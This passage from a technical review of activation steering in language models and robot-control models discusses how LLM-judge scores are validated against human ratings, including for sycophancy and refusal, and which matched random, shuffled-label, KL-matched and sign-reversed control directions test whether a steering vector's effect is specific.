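Language may be unusually easy to control because nearly every token belongs to one language or the other, and once a reply has begun in Chinese, more Chinese becomes likely. The replies were also short, at most 40 tokens. The character count shows which script the model used but not whether it wrote an answer or just repeated characters, so Srivastav measured repetition and meaning separately.

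### Robot speed

Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, applied the same approach to models that control a robot arm. Such a model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs small movements. In a simulator, the experimenters calculated speed from the movements themselves. If one action moves the gripper by Δx, Δy and Δz, its speed is

√(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

They also recorded how far the gripper traveled up and down, and whether the robot completed its task.

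Khayatan and colleagues let the steered model control a robot, so every movement changed the next image and errors could accumulate over the whole task. The equivalent of a multiple-choice test would be to show the model a recorded image and check whether steering changes its next movement.

Linear steering worked poorly under these conditions. Steering with mean differences or with the weights of a regression trained to predict the behavior often left speed unchanged, and edits meant to raise speed often moved it in the same direction as edits meant to lower it. Prompts such as "go faster" were also unreliable. As in other cases, linear probes could decode the behaviors from the activations even though linear steering didn't reliably control them.

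DiMaS replaces the fixed direction with a mapping between examples. To make the robot faster, it finds the stored slow-movement activation closest to the current one, then moves the current activation part of the way toward the paired fast-movement activation. A linear probe switches the edit off when the movement is already fast. DiMaS changed speed in both directions in two models, SmolVLA and π0.5, and largely preserved task success. The comparison with mean differences is somewhat uneven, because that method edited the part of the model that processes images and text, while DiMaS edited the part that generates movements. The regression baseline is a fairer comparison, since Khayatan and colleagues tried it in both places.

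Vertical movement was harder to change. DiMaS controlled it in both directions only in π0.5, and task success fell. When the robot had to put an object in a basket, reducing vertical movement kept the gripper too low to lift the object over the side.

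## Ratings by language models and by people

Many of the free-generation results above, including the rise in sycophancy, are averages of scores from a language model judge. A judge can score far more replies than a group of volunteers can, but its scores are evidence about behavior only if they track the ratings a careful reader would give. Researchers check this by having people rate a sample of the same replies. In steering studies, the results of this check have ranged from close agreement to outright failure.

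### What a judge's score estimates

A typical judge prompt contains a definition of the behavior, the user's question, the model's reply and a rating scale. The template in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) also includes descriptions of four rating levels, a worked example of each and an instruction to answer with a single rating token. In their free-text test of the published CAA vectors, Gao and colleagues described only the two ends of a 0-to-10 scale. For sycophancy, 0 meant a reply that offered an independent challenge and put truth first, and 10 meant one that put agreement ahead of truth or evidence.

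The score for one reply can be written as q + b + e, where q is the score a careful reader would give under the same rubric, b is the judge's bias and e is random error. Over many replies e averages out, so the measured effect of steering is

Δq + Δb

where Δ means the steered average minus the unsteered one. A judge that is always two points too generous does no harm, because b is the same in both conditions and cancels. A judge that prefers long replies is a problem if steering makes replies longer, because Δb then looks like a change in behavior.

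A good validation therefore checks changes in scores as well as the scores themselves. Gao and colleagues did this for 12 combinations of model, behavior and steering strength. The effects computed from human ratings and from judge ratings correlated at 0.887 and had the same sign in 10 of the 12.

### AxBench's three scores

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues steer a model toward a concept while it answers ordinary user instructions. A judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which Jørgensen and Hansen write out as

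score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three is zero, the formula divides by zero, and the overall score counts as zero.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third row could be a reply that is fluent and about the concept but doesn't address the question. Its harmonic mean is zero, whereas an ordinary mean would rank it above a reply that is passable in every respect.

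This choice makes some of the judge's mistakes change the overall score much more than others. If a judge wrongly raises the instruction score in the third row from 0 to 1, the overall score jumps from 0 to 1.5. Wrongly raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. Results also depend on whether the three scores are combined before or after averaging across replies. Suppose a method produces one reply scored 2, 0, 2 and another scored 0, 2, 2. Each has an overall score of 0, so the method's average is 0. But its averages on the three scales are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. So a reader can't recover AxBench's overall score from a table of the three averages.

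A single rating could not distinguish a model that ignored the question from one that ignored the steering, so it makes sense to split the rubric. Separate prompts also limit what the judge is given. AxBench's fluency judge gets only the reply, its instruction judge gets the reply and the instruction, and its concept judge gets the reply and the concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) copied this setup for human raters, who scored fluency before seeing the instruction and instruction-following before seeing the concept. They could not change earlier scores, so seeing a strange concept could not affect their fluency ratings.

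The concept score is the hardest of the three to interpret. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, it measures whether the text "naturally" includes the concept. A reply might explain how to boil an egg and then add that the Golden Gate Bridge is orange. It mentions the bridge, the instructions are fine and the grammar is correct. A judge that objects to the awkward insertion might give 1 for the concept, but the overall score would still be 1.5 out of 2. A high overall score can therefore mean only that steering made the concept appear, not that the model used it sensibly.

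For some concepts, the three scores barely make sense together. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* left punctuation and function words out of its human study, on the grounds that nobody can tell successful steering toward them from broken text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) gives a similar example with emojis, where a reply that defines machine learning and includes a few emojis counts as success, while a reply that is only a long string of emojis counts as over-steered. The judge in that study assigns one of three labels (under-steered, successfully steered or over-steered), which is coarser than AxBench's scores but has the judge make the distinction directly.

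### Agreement and chance

Validation studies report several statistics under the name of agreement, and they aren't interchangeable. The simplest is the percentage of cases in which two raters give the same label. It can be high merely because one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two raters would reach if they used each label as often as they actually do, but independently of each other.

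*Genesis Steering* (2026) used a judge and a separate trained classifier, HarmBench, to label 45,200 replies to harmful requests. The two agreed on 94.9 percent of replies. The judge found compliance in 10.0 percent and the classifier found harm in 11.5 percent, so two raters labeling independently at those rates would agree about 81 percent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is 0.74. The same figures imply that both flagged about 8.2 percent of replies and at least one flagged 13.3 percent. The replies flagged by at least one rater are the ones that matter for a claim that steering made a model comply more often, and the two agreed on only about three in five of them.

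Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ignores any constant difference between them, so a judge that scores every reply three points higher than people do can still reach an r of 1. Both Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ, which correlates ranks, depend on the sample. If the sample contains only very good and very bad replies, nearly any judge's scores will correlate well with people's. If all the replies are similar in quality, small disagreements will have a large effect on the correlation.

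### How closely judges match people

In AxBench's own check, five people each scored 30 steered texts from Gemma 2 9B. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.58 between the judge and the people and 0.57 among the people themselves, so the judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a reasonable standard for a judge, but a correlation of 0.58 leaves about two thirds of the variance in a person's ratings unexplained. The 30 texts also came from six steering methods, so each rater saw only about five per method, far too few to show whether the judge favors any method.

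People can agree much more closely when the rubric and the replies are less ambiguous. Gao and colleagues had two volunteers score 180 replies without knowing the model, the steering strength or the judges' scores. The volunteers differed by at least three points on 17 replies, and one of the study's authors settled those scores under the same blinding.

| Comparison | Pearson r | Spearman ρ | Within one point |
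|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer with volunteer | 0.930 | 0.896 | 82.2% |
| Judges' median with final human score, all replies | 0.927 | 0.826 | 81.7% |
| Hallucination only | 0.962 | 0.966 | 78.3% |
| Refusal only | 0.881 | 0.649 | 85.0% |
| Sycophancy only | 0.943 | 0.756 | 81.7% |

Refusal has the highest share of scores within one point and the lowest rank correlation. We would expect this if most replies sat near one end of the scale, because judges and people would then give most of them almost identical scores, and the order among near-ties would be mostly noise. This pattern is consistent with the possible ceiling effect in the same study's refusal scores. The judges can probably tell a refusal from an answer, but the validation gives less evidence about whether they could detect a slightly firmer refusal.

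Averaging several people's scores also raises their correlation with the judge's, because it removes some of each person's noise. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) recruited 15 people online to rate the quality of analogies with the same rubric as the judge, and averaged their scores for each of 90 replies. The judge's scores correlated with these averages at ρ = 0.663. That is not clearly better than AxBench's 0.58, which compared the judge with individual raters. AxBench's five raters correlated with one another at 0.57, which implies that the judge would have reached about 0.72 against their average if all five had scored the same texts.

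In the analogy study, agreement was 0.807 for Qwen's replies, 0.604 for Gemma's and 0.502 for Llama's. Steering had little effect on Llama, so its replies differed less from one another and were harder to rank. Judges may therefore look least reliable when effects are small, which is when a study most needs them.

Disagreement can also be systematic. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares a language model judge's ratings with those of its authors, who divided 1,200 texts among themselves and scored them from 0 to 2 without knowing where each came from. Agreement was adequate on concept and fluency but lower on instruction following. Much of the difference came from 176 texts, about 15 percent of the total, that a person rated as only weakly related to the instruction and the judge rated as strongly related. Apart from that mismatch, agreement was close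 to the level on the other scales. If a text has full marks for concept and fluency, raising its instruction score from 1 to 2 raises its harmonic mean from 1.5 to 2. This error cancels in a comparison between methods only if they all produce such texts equally often.

### Choosing between a steered reply and its baseline

A judge can compare the steered and unsteered replies side by side and say which shows more of the behavior, instead of scoring each one separately. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) chose this method in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* because absolute scores were too coarse to detect small shifts in emphasis. They steered Llama 3.2 3B to stress one of four values, such as social justice or scientific accuracy, when answering questions about climate. A judge then compared each steered reply with the unsteered one on all four values.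 The net effect is the steered replies' win rate on the intended value minus their average win rate on the other three.

API judges from different model families agreed only moderately on single comparisons (κ = 0.393). Another judge, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the majority verdict of the main judge, DeepSeek, on 55.6 percent of 6,400 comparisons (κ = 0.353). But the two judges gave similar results for whole methods. The net effect of ordinary steering was 5.9 points by DeepSeek's ratings and 4.0 by Llama's. For a version that corrects for overlap between the four directions, it was 14.0 points by DeepSeek's ratings and 13.5 by Llama's.

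Random errors allow both things to be true. Suppose the steered reply really wins 65 percent of comparisons, and a judge reverses 30 percent of verdicts at random. The measured win rate is then

0.65 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.56

The effect shrinks from 15 points above chance to 6 but stays positive. Those 6 points are 1.7 standard errors with 200 comparisons and 3.4 with 800. A larger sample can therefore make up for a noisy judge, but not for a bias that the judges share, which is possible even when two judges' averages agree.

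Human ratings are a better check. People compared 240 of the same pairs, and their majority label matched the judge's on 70.4 percent of them (κ = 0.508). The three people who labeled every pair agreed less with one another (κ = 0.405). Pan and colleagues left out a fifth annotator whose labels were almost unrelated to those of the judge and the other people. That was probably sensible, but excluding someone partly for low agreement with the judge makes the reported agreement look somewhat better.

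The published rates and group sizes imply the following counts of pairs in which people picked the steered reply:

| Value the raters looked for | Ordinary steering | Corrected steering |
|---|---|---|
| The intended one | 7 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| One of the others | 9 of 78 | 9 of 66 |

People therefore also found the corrected method more specific, although the difference in the first row is only about two standard errors. The reason seems to differ between the two sets of ratings. In DeepSeek's ratings, the correction hardly changed the win rate on the intended value (55.2 to 56.8 percent) and mainly lowered it on the others (49.4 to 42.9 percent). In the human ratings, most of the change was on the intended value. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, because DeepSeek's win rates count a tie as half a win and the human rates count it as no win. Still, the evidence that the correction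 helps is stronger than the evidence that it works by reducing unwanted effects.

### A judge that failed its test

Validation is most useful when researchers decide in advance what would count as failure. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) required its judge, Gemma 3 27B, to reach a macro-F1 of 0.80 against human labels, but the judge reached 0.562. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

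Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy. They used 64 science facts, each in two prompts, one with a user who had the fact wrong and one with a user who had it right. A model that has merely become argumentative will correct the first user but also contradict the second. Three people each labeled 1,368 replies, including some produced under control directions, and all three agreed every time on whether a reply stated the fact correctly.

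The choice of statistic matters here because one label is much more common than the others. People marked 1,141 replies correct, 146 false and 34 mixed, and left 47 unresolved. A judge that called every reply correct would be right 83 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 on these four labels would be 0.23. Gemma's macro-F1 was 0.405. For at least one of the study's main labels, Gemma's F1 was zero, meaning it identified no cases of that label correctly.

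Luo and colleagues therefore based their conclusions about factual correction on the human ratings:

| Model | Change in correct replies, user wrong | Change in correct replies, user right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 points (at least +4.7) | +3.1 points (at least −6.3) | pass |
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 points (at least −9.4) | 0 | fail |

The figures in brackets are 99 percent lower bounds. To pass, the first had to be above zero and the second above −10 points. DeepSeek's net gain was 11 facts out of 64, and Qwen's was one. The test did not establish an improvement for Qwen, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

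The judge's labels alone would have suggested that steering made DeepSeek's replies worse, since the share labeled correct, suitably worded for the user and free of other faults fell from 92.2 to 85.9 percent. This measure covers more than factual correctness, so the drop doesn't directly contradict the human result. The judge was poorly calibrated, so its labels are weak evidence that the replies got worse. It labeled 246,528 replies, far too many for the human raters, and Luo and colleagues treated all those labels as exploratory.

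The human ratings are also limited evidence. Nearly all replies reached the 64-token limit, so the raters mostly read only the beginnings of replies. They agreed almost perfectly, partly because the replies were easy to rate, since every reply was relevant and all but one were coherent.

### Clear categories and matters of degree

It seems natural that judges should do better on a clear category, such as whether a model refused, than on a matter of degree or a close comparison. The studies that report kappa mostly fit this expectation:

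| Decision | Study | Raters compared | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-, successfully or over-steered | *When is Your LLM Steerable?* | judge and people | 0.83 |
| Complied with a harmful request or not | *Genesis Steering* | judge and classifier | 0.74 |
| Which reply stresses a value more | Pan and colleagues | judge and people | 0.51 |
| Which reply stresses a value more | Pan and colleagues | judges | 0.39 |

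*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an intermediate level of agreement, with a kappa of 0.62 between its judge and the majority of three people on which of two outputs leaned further toward a named side of a concept. These results are hard to compare because the studies differ in their models, judges and the size of their steering effects, and because kappa depends on how common each label is.

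A comparison within one study is more convincing. Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark specifies behaviors at three levels of detail, had people rate the target behavior in 432 replies. The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.83 for general attitudes, 0.84 for manner of expression and 0.95 for exact wording. A rule about wording leaves less to interpretation. It may also produce mostly very high or very low scores, which alone would raise the correlation, but the weighted kappa was also highest for exact wording (0.92, against 0.83 and 0.84).

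Two results don't fit the expectation that raters agree more on clear categories than on matters of degree. The language-model judges used by Gao and colleagues matched people almost as well as people matched each other, even though they rated sycophancy on a 0-to-10 scale. The comparison used replies at opposite steering strengths, which probably included many clear cases. In SteerCheck, the truth labels were so clear that three people never disagreed, yet the judge applied them badly. The expectation holds better for people than for judges. A clear category makes agreement possible, but each combination of judge and prompt still has to be tested on it.

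### Blinding, wording and the choice of judges

Raters who know which reply is steered may look harder for the behavior in it. The cross-modal study hid the layer, the strength and the identity of the steered output, and showed each pair in random order. It also chose at random which side of the concept to ask about. This guards against raters who simply pick the more vivid output, because their answers would count for the steering when the question names the intended side and against it when the question names the opposite side. Even with blinding, strong steering can leave odd phrasing that reveals which reply was steered.

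The rubric's wording also needs checking. In most of these studies, people used the same instructions as the judge. This tests whether the judge applies the rubric as people do, but not whether the rubric measures the right thing. Gao and colleagues, for example, defined a refusal score of 0 as substantive compliance and 10 as explicitly withholding help. A reply that changes the subject does neither, and two raters could agree on its score even if that score is a poor measure of refusal. Asking some people whether the model refused, without showing them the rubric, would expose such gaps.

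Using several judges protects against the biases of any one of them. Gao and colleagues' three judges put the average increase in hallucination at 1.45, 1.49 and 1.84 points, and the increase in sycophancy at 1.01, 1.02 and 1.08. None found a reliable change in refusal. However, the judges used the scale differently: Claude gave every score from 0 to 10, while Gemini favored the values that the rubric described. *MetaSteer* (2026) also found that some judges consistently gave higher scores than others, notably to certain steering methods, although the ranking of methods stayed stable. It is therefore safest to compare scores given by the same judge to different conditions, rather than scores from different studies.

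A larger judge model is not necessarily closer to human opinion. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* used labels from the small model GPT-5-nano, which agreed better with three human annotators (κ = 0.83) than with the much stronger GPT-5.5 (κ = 0.74).

Small samples of human ratings limit all of this evidence. With 30 texts, a correlation of 0.58 between two raters has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.78. In the study by Gao and colleagues, 60 of the 180 replies are about refusal, but these come from only ten questions, each answered by two models at three strengths. Even if all 60 were independent, the interval for the rank correlation of 0.649 would run from about 0.47 to 0.78.

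Rare behaviors make the problem worse. If 10 percent of replies comply with a harmful request, a random sample of 100 contains about ten that do, and the judge could miss three of them with little effect on overall agreement. Researchers can instead pick replies for human rating from each condition and from each label the judge assigned, but they have to weight the results back to the original proportions before reporting an overall error rate.

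## Whether the intended direction caused the change

Suppose a reliable judge finds that a steered model agrees with mistaken users less often. The steering vector may have made the model give more weight to the facts, as intended. It may also have made the model contrary, made the word "No" more likely, or disturbed the computation enough to weaken the model's tendency to agree. Each would change the behavior, but only the extra weight on facts would mean that the intended concept caused the change. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters repeat the test with matched controls, which are directions that share the steering vector's size or disruptiveness but should lack the concept.

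### Four controls and what they rule out

| Control | How to make it | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Draw a direction at random and scale it to the steering vector's length | Any push of this size has the same effect |
| Shuffled labels | Swap the positive and negative example in each pair with probability one half, then average as usual | Any vector built from these examples has the same effect |
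| Random direction matched on off-target KL | Scale a random direction until it changes predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector does | Any equally disruptive push has the same effect |
| Reversed sign | Subtract the vector instead of adding it | The effect doesn't depend on which way the vector points |

A random direction alone can be too weak a comparison. Shih and colleagues compared their function vectors with other directions of the same length. In Llama 3.1 8B, the function vector achieved 82 percent of the gain from correct examples, and none of four comparison directions achieved more than 9 percent. In Qwen2.5 7B, the function vector achieved 54 percent, but three structured comparison directions achieved 61 to 67 percent. A random direction achieved only 18 percent, so using it as the only comparison would have made the effect look specific to the function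 vector.

### Why equal length need not mean equal disruption

Off-target KL, written κ, measures disruption directly. On a prompt unrelated to the target behavior, let p be the unsteered next-token probabilities and q the steered ones. Their Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Averaging it over many unrelated prompts gives κ.

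To see how κ depends on direction, add cv to the activation, where v is a direction of length one and c is the strength. A small edit changes the logits by about cJv, where J is the Jacobian from the section on geometry. KL has its minimum at c = 0, so the term proportional to c vanishes, a step that the proof in *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) spells out. The leading term is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by p. Only the variance matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. In matrix form, averaged over the prompts, this is

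κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

Here vᵀ is v written as a row, and F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The product vᵀFv is the variance of the logit changes per unit of squared strength, and it can differ greatly between two directions of equal length.

In the toy model, adding (0, 1, 0) has no effect on the output, so its KL is zero. Adding (1, 0, 0), which is just as long, gives a KL of 0.05 by the formula and 0.07 by exact calculation. The two values differ because the formula is accurate only for small edits. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) adds that the exact value can be above or below the approximation.

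Real models are just as uneven in their sensitivity. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computed this kind of matrix for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and found that sensitivity fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred principal directions. A random vector spreads its length over all 768 directions, so much of it goes into ones that barely affect the output. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the KL response to perturbations of equal size differed by a factor of up to about 70 between directions. A steering vector that lies in a sensitive direction can therefore outperform a random vector of equal length simply because it disturbs the model more.

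Matching κ removes this advantage. If g is the gradient of the behavior score s, a small edit changes the score by about c(g·v). Solving the formula for κ gives the strength c, and substituting it gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) (g·v) / √(vᵀFv)

When the amount of disruption, κ, is fixed, directions differ only in how much they change the behavior. In practice, experimenters measure κ and search for the strength that gives the chosen value instead of relying on the approximation.

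### The audit of Qwen3-14B

In their SteerCheck audit, Luo and colleagues tested a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, using 128 two-choice questions. They used three families of 320 controls. Isotropic directions are uniformly random, PCA directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most, and sign-randomized directions come from shuffled labels. They scaled every direction to a κ between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at any behavioral score.

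The CAA vector raised the likelihood margin by 4.23.

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat CAA | Adjusted p | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

Before seeing these results, Luo and colleagues registered their criterion for passing as an adjusted p-value below 0.01 against every family. If k of the 320 controls do at least as well as CAA, the unadjusted p-value is (k + 1)/321, and a Holm correction then accounts for testing three families. CAA failed narrowly, since four sign-randomized directions did better and the criterion allowed for only two.

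The vector also had to beat the controls on the questions where it performed worst. The seventh-lowest of its 128 effects was −1.50, which was no better than the controls in any family. This result makes the overall verdict negative, but nobody had established how often this part of the test would detect a real effect. The audit therefore failed to establish that the vector is specific, but it didn't show that the vector is unspecific.

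Sign reversal gave a much clearer result. Subtracting the vector changed the margin by −3.90, so about 4.07 of the effect reverses with the sign and only 0.17 does not. Random isotropic directions raised the margin by an average of 1.12, about a quarter of the CAA effect. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so anything that reverses with the sign cancels out of that average. The 1.12 must therefore come from disruption itself, perhaps because a disturbance weakens whatever preference for agreeing the model has.

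Luo and colleagues rebuilt the vector from the same new source and tested it on 1,024 new questions. In Qwen, the margin rose by 0.37 when they added the vector and fell by 0.90 when they subtracted it, but accuracy did not reliably improve. DeepSeek-V2-Lite passed on neither measure, and in Gemma 3 27B the margin fell by 0.13 when it should have risen.

### Why shuffled directions resemble the original

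Shuffling labels sounds as if it should erase the concept, yet a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the CAA vector. If dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i, a shuffled direction is

v_shuf = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. Suppose all the differences were identical. The signs would rarely cancel exactly, so the sum would be some multiple of the same vector, and rescaling would restore its full strength. About half the controls would then be the steering vector and half its reverse. A perfectly consistent concept vector would fail the test.

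With real differences, the typical cosine, measured by its standard deviation, is about

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where u is the CAA direction and rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels out of the ratio, so adding more examples doesn't remove the overlap. For the audited vector, A was 0.61 and the measured value 0.58. Across 21 sets of stored activations, all from two related Qwen series, simulated values ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

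The p-value is valid despite the overlap. The test assumes that if the labels carried no information, either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive one. Every relabeling would then be equally likely, including those that nearly reproduce the original. But the overlap limits what we can conclude when a vector fails the test. The four directions that beat CAA had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it, so they show only that directions similar to CAA's work as well, not that a direction without the concept would.

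Controls less similar to the steering vector also produced much of the effect. Across all 960 controls, those with an average cosine of 0.30 had 73 percent of the CAA effect, and those at 0.49 had 85 percent. Matching on KL may explain why the effect falls so slowly as the cosine decreases. Suppose a control consists of 0.3 of the steering vector and 0.95 of an unrelated direction whose vᵀFv is a tenth as large. At equal length, it has about 30 percent of the effect. But it also produces a smaller KL, so matching κ allows 2.35 times the strength, which brings the effect to about 70 percent. This calculation ignores any interaction between the two parts.

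The audit therefore supports the claim that the vector's direction matters, but not that it is the only direction that would work. Venkatesh and Kurapath reached a similar conclusion by testing 50 random directions at right angles to a steering vector, one at a time. Nearly all had a negligible effect on each trait, so many different mixtures of the vector and these directions should steer about equally well.

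### Checking that the test can be passed

A failed test is weak evidence if no vector could pass it, so after the audit Luo and colleagues ran positive controls on behaviors where they expected steering to have a clearer effect. They used 512 test items and 999 directions per family. Steering from English to French passed every part of the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Steering toward less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

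These passes are fragile, since none survived a sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10. In the usual notation, Γ limits how far the odds of a label can depart from even, so at 1.10 one member of a pair can have up to a 52.4 percent chance of being the positive one, instead of 50 percent. People who write contrasting examples could easily introduce an imbalance of that size.

The positive controls also used a different shuffle, with exactly eight plus signs and eight minus signs in every block of 16 pairs. This balance cancels whatever all the differences have in common, so the shuffled directions probably overlapped less with the original direction than the audit's did, which would make the test easier to pass. The results show that a vector can pass a test of this kind, but we can't infer from them how the French vector would have done under the audit's shuffle.

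### Controls at 109 operating points

*How Far Can You Steer?* reaches a more favorable verdict on CAA. After fixing its operating points, the study compared each of the 109 distinct ones with 20 controls of each kind, using held-out two-choice questions. The average gain from CAA, measured as a change in probability in the intended direction, was 0.124. The results for the controls, pooled over the four models, were:

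| Control | Average gain of the control | Operating points where CAA beat its 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels, equal length | 0.001 | 72% |
| Random, matched on off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |

For the KL match, the study used 48 prompts about the other six behaviors and accepted a random direction if its κ was within 10 percent of the steering vector's. The search found a match for 94.7 percent of the attempted controls.

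The near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they seem. Shuffled directions are as likely to point against the steering vector as along it, so their average would be near zero even if individual ones reproduced most of the effect. The average also combines operating points that add the vector with ones that subtract it, and counts a change as a gain only if it goes the intended way. A disturbance that always raised a behavior would therefore count as a gain in half the cases and a loss in the other half, which could hide the kind of general effect that appeared as 1.12 in the Qwen audit.

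The last column is more informative. With 20 controls, the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest control effects, so a vector no better than the controls would exceed it at about 5 to 10 percent of operating points. CAA exceeded it at 72 percent of operating points even against shuffled-label controls, but at only 53 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

CAA beat ordinary random directions in both studies, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They differ on shuffled labels, and how each study set the dose could explain much of that difference. *How Far Can You Steer?* gave shuffled directions the same length as the CAA vector, so one with a cosine of 0.5 to that vector would have roughly half its effect. Luo and colleagues matched shuffled directions to CAA on KL, and those with a similar cosine had 85 percent of its effect.

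The two studies also used different standards of proof. The frontier study used twenty controls, which can't produce a p-value below 1/21 (about 0.048), and it treats its percentiles as descriptive. The Qwen audit used 320 controls and a threshold of 0.01, so a few controls closely related to the vector were enough to make it fail. The frontier study covers seven behaviors and four models, while the Qwen audit covers one behavior at one layer of one model. The frontier study gives better evidence that CAA directions usually matter, but the Qwen audit tests a single vector more strictly.

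Neither set of controls settles the question for free text, because both studies ran them on two-choice questions.

### Random directions that change the behavior

Some random directions have no measurable effect. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, random vectors left the overall score of Gemma 2 9B's replies at about 3.22, while an analogy vector of the same length raised it to 3.94. Subtracting the analogy vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the replies' rated quality from 3.22 to 2.41.

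Other random directions change the behavior under study. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 3.1 32B as it wrote stories, targeting the share of events that change relations between characters, such as a new alliance. The steering direction came from a probe that predicts whether the next event will be one of these. The control was one random direction at right angles to it, applied at the same strength. Each condition had 100 stories with matched random seeds, and a language model labeled the events.

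| Strength | Probe direction added | Probe direction subtracted | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 points | −24.4 points | −6.6 points |
| 32 | +26.1 points | −32.7 points | −7.8 points |

The random direction lowered the share of social events at both strengths, with 95 percent intervals of −11.2 to −1.9 and −12.9 to −2.7 points. The annotator flagged none of these stories as degenerate, so broken text doesn't seem to explain the drop.

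The choice of baseline therefore changes the estimate. At strength 16, subtracting the probe direction lowered the share by 24.4 points compared with no steering, but by 17.8 compared with the random direction. Adding the probe direction raised the share by 17.1 points compared with no steering and by 23.7 compared with the random direction. Both effects appear with either baseline, so the conclusion that the probe direction affects the stories still holds.

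How much to subtract for general disruption is less clear. A single random direction may have its own effect that reverses with its sign, and Jung and colleagues did not test its opposite. The part of the probe direction's effect that doesn't reverse gives another estimate: (17.1 − 24.4)/2, or −3.6 points, at strength 16, and −3.3 points at strength 32. Both estimates suggest that disruption lowers the share of social events, but by different amounts. Testing several random directions, each with both signs, would give a firmer answer.

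In a pilot with Gemma 4 31B, reversing the sign of the steering vector showed that the intervention had failed. At strength 8, adding the probe direction lowered the share of social events by 11.7 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 13.9 points. Most of the stories in both conditions had degenerated. An experimenter who had only subtracted the vector could have mistaken the drop for the intended effect.

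### Concepts that come with something else

None of the four controls can separate the concept from something that accompanies it in every training pair. In the examples behind the Qwen audit, the answer that resisted the user always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". Swapping the labels swaps these words along with the concept, and reversing the vector reverses both. A vector that only promoted "No" could therefore pass the same controls as one that promoted independent judgment. Telling the two apart requires a different test, such as reassigning the answers, as Gao and colleagues did.

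For sycophancy, experimenters can also vary whether the user is right, as Luo and colleagues did with paired prompts about science facts. They scored Qwen and DeepSeek by the likelihood of complete response choices and, separately, by the likelihood of correct and incorrect continuations. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering favored correcting the mistaken user. In three of them, it also lowered the score for agreeing with the user who was right, which suggests that it made the models more likely to oppose users in general. DeepSeek's score for agreeing with correct users fell under both methods, although human raters found no such loss in its written replies.

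A more general version compares vectors for two concepts that should compete. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Both came from the difference between an instruction to apply the framework and a neutral instruction. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework. If Y_K(v_U) is the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector, and so on, the specificity of the pair is

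½[Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U) + Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)]

Anything that both vectors do equally cancels out, including a general push toward ethical reasoning.

In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, instructions raised the requested framework's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes totaled 0.75 to 1 point. The steering vectors' specificity was reliably below 1/12 in every configuration of the main experiment. At the higher strength, up to a third of the paired answers were identical word for word. The direction separating the two frameworks made up only 5 to 8 percent of each vector's squared length. Most of the rest seems to represent a request to apply some ethical framework, since it aligned with the effect of an instruction that named no framework.

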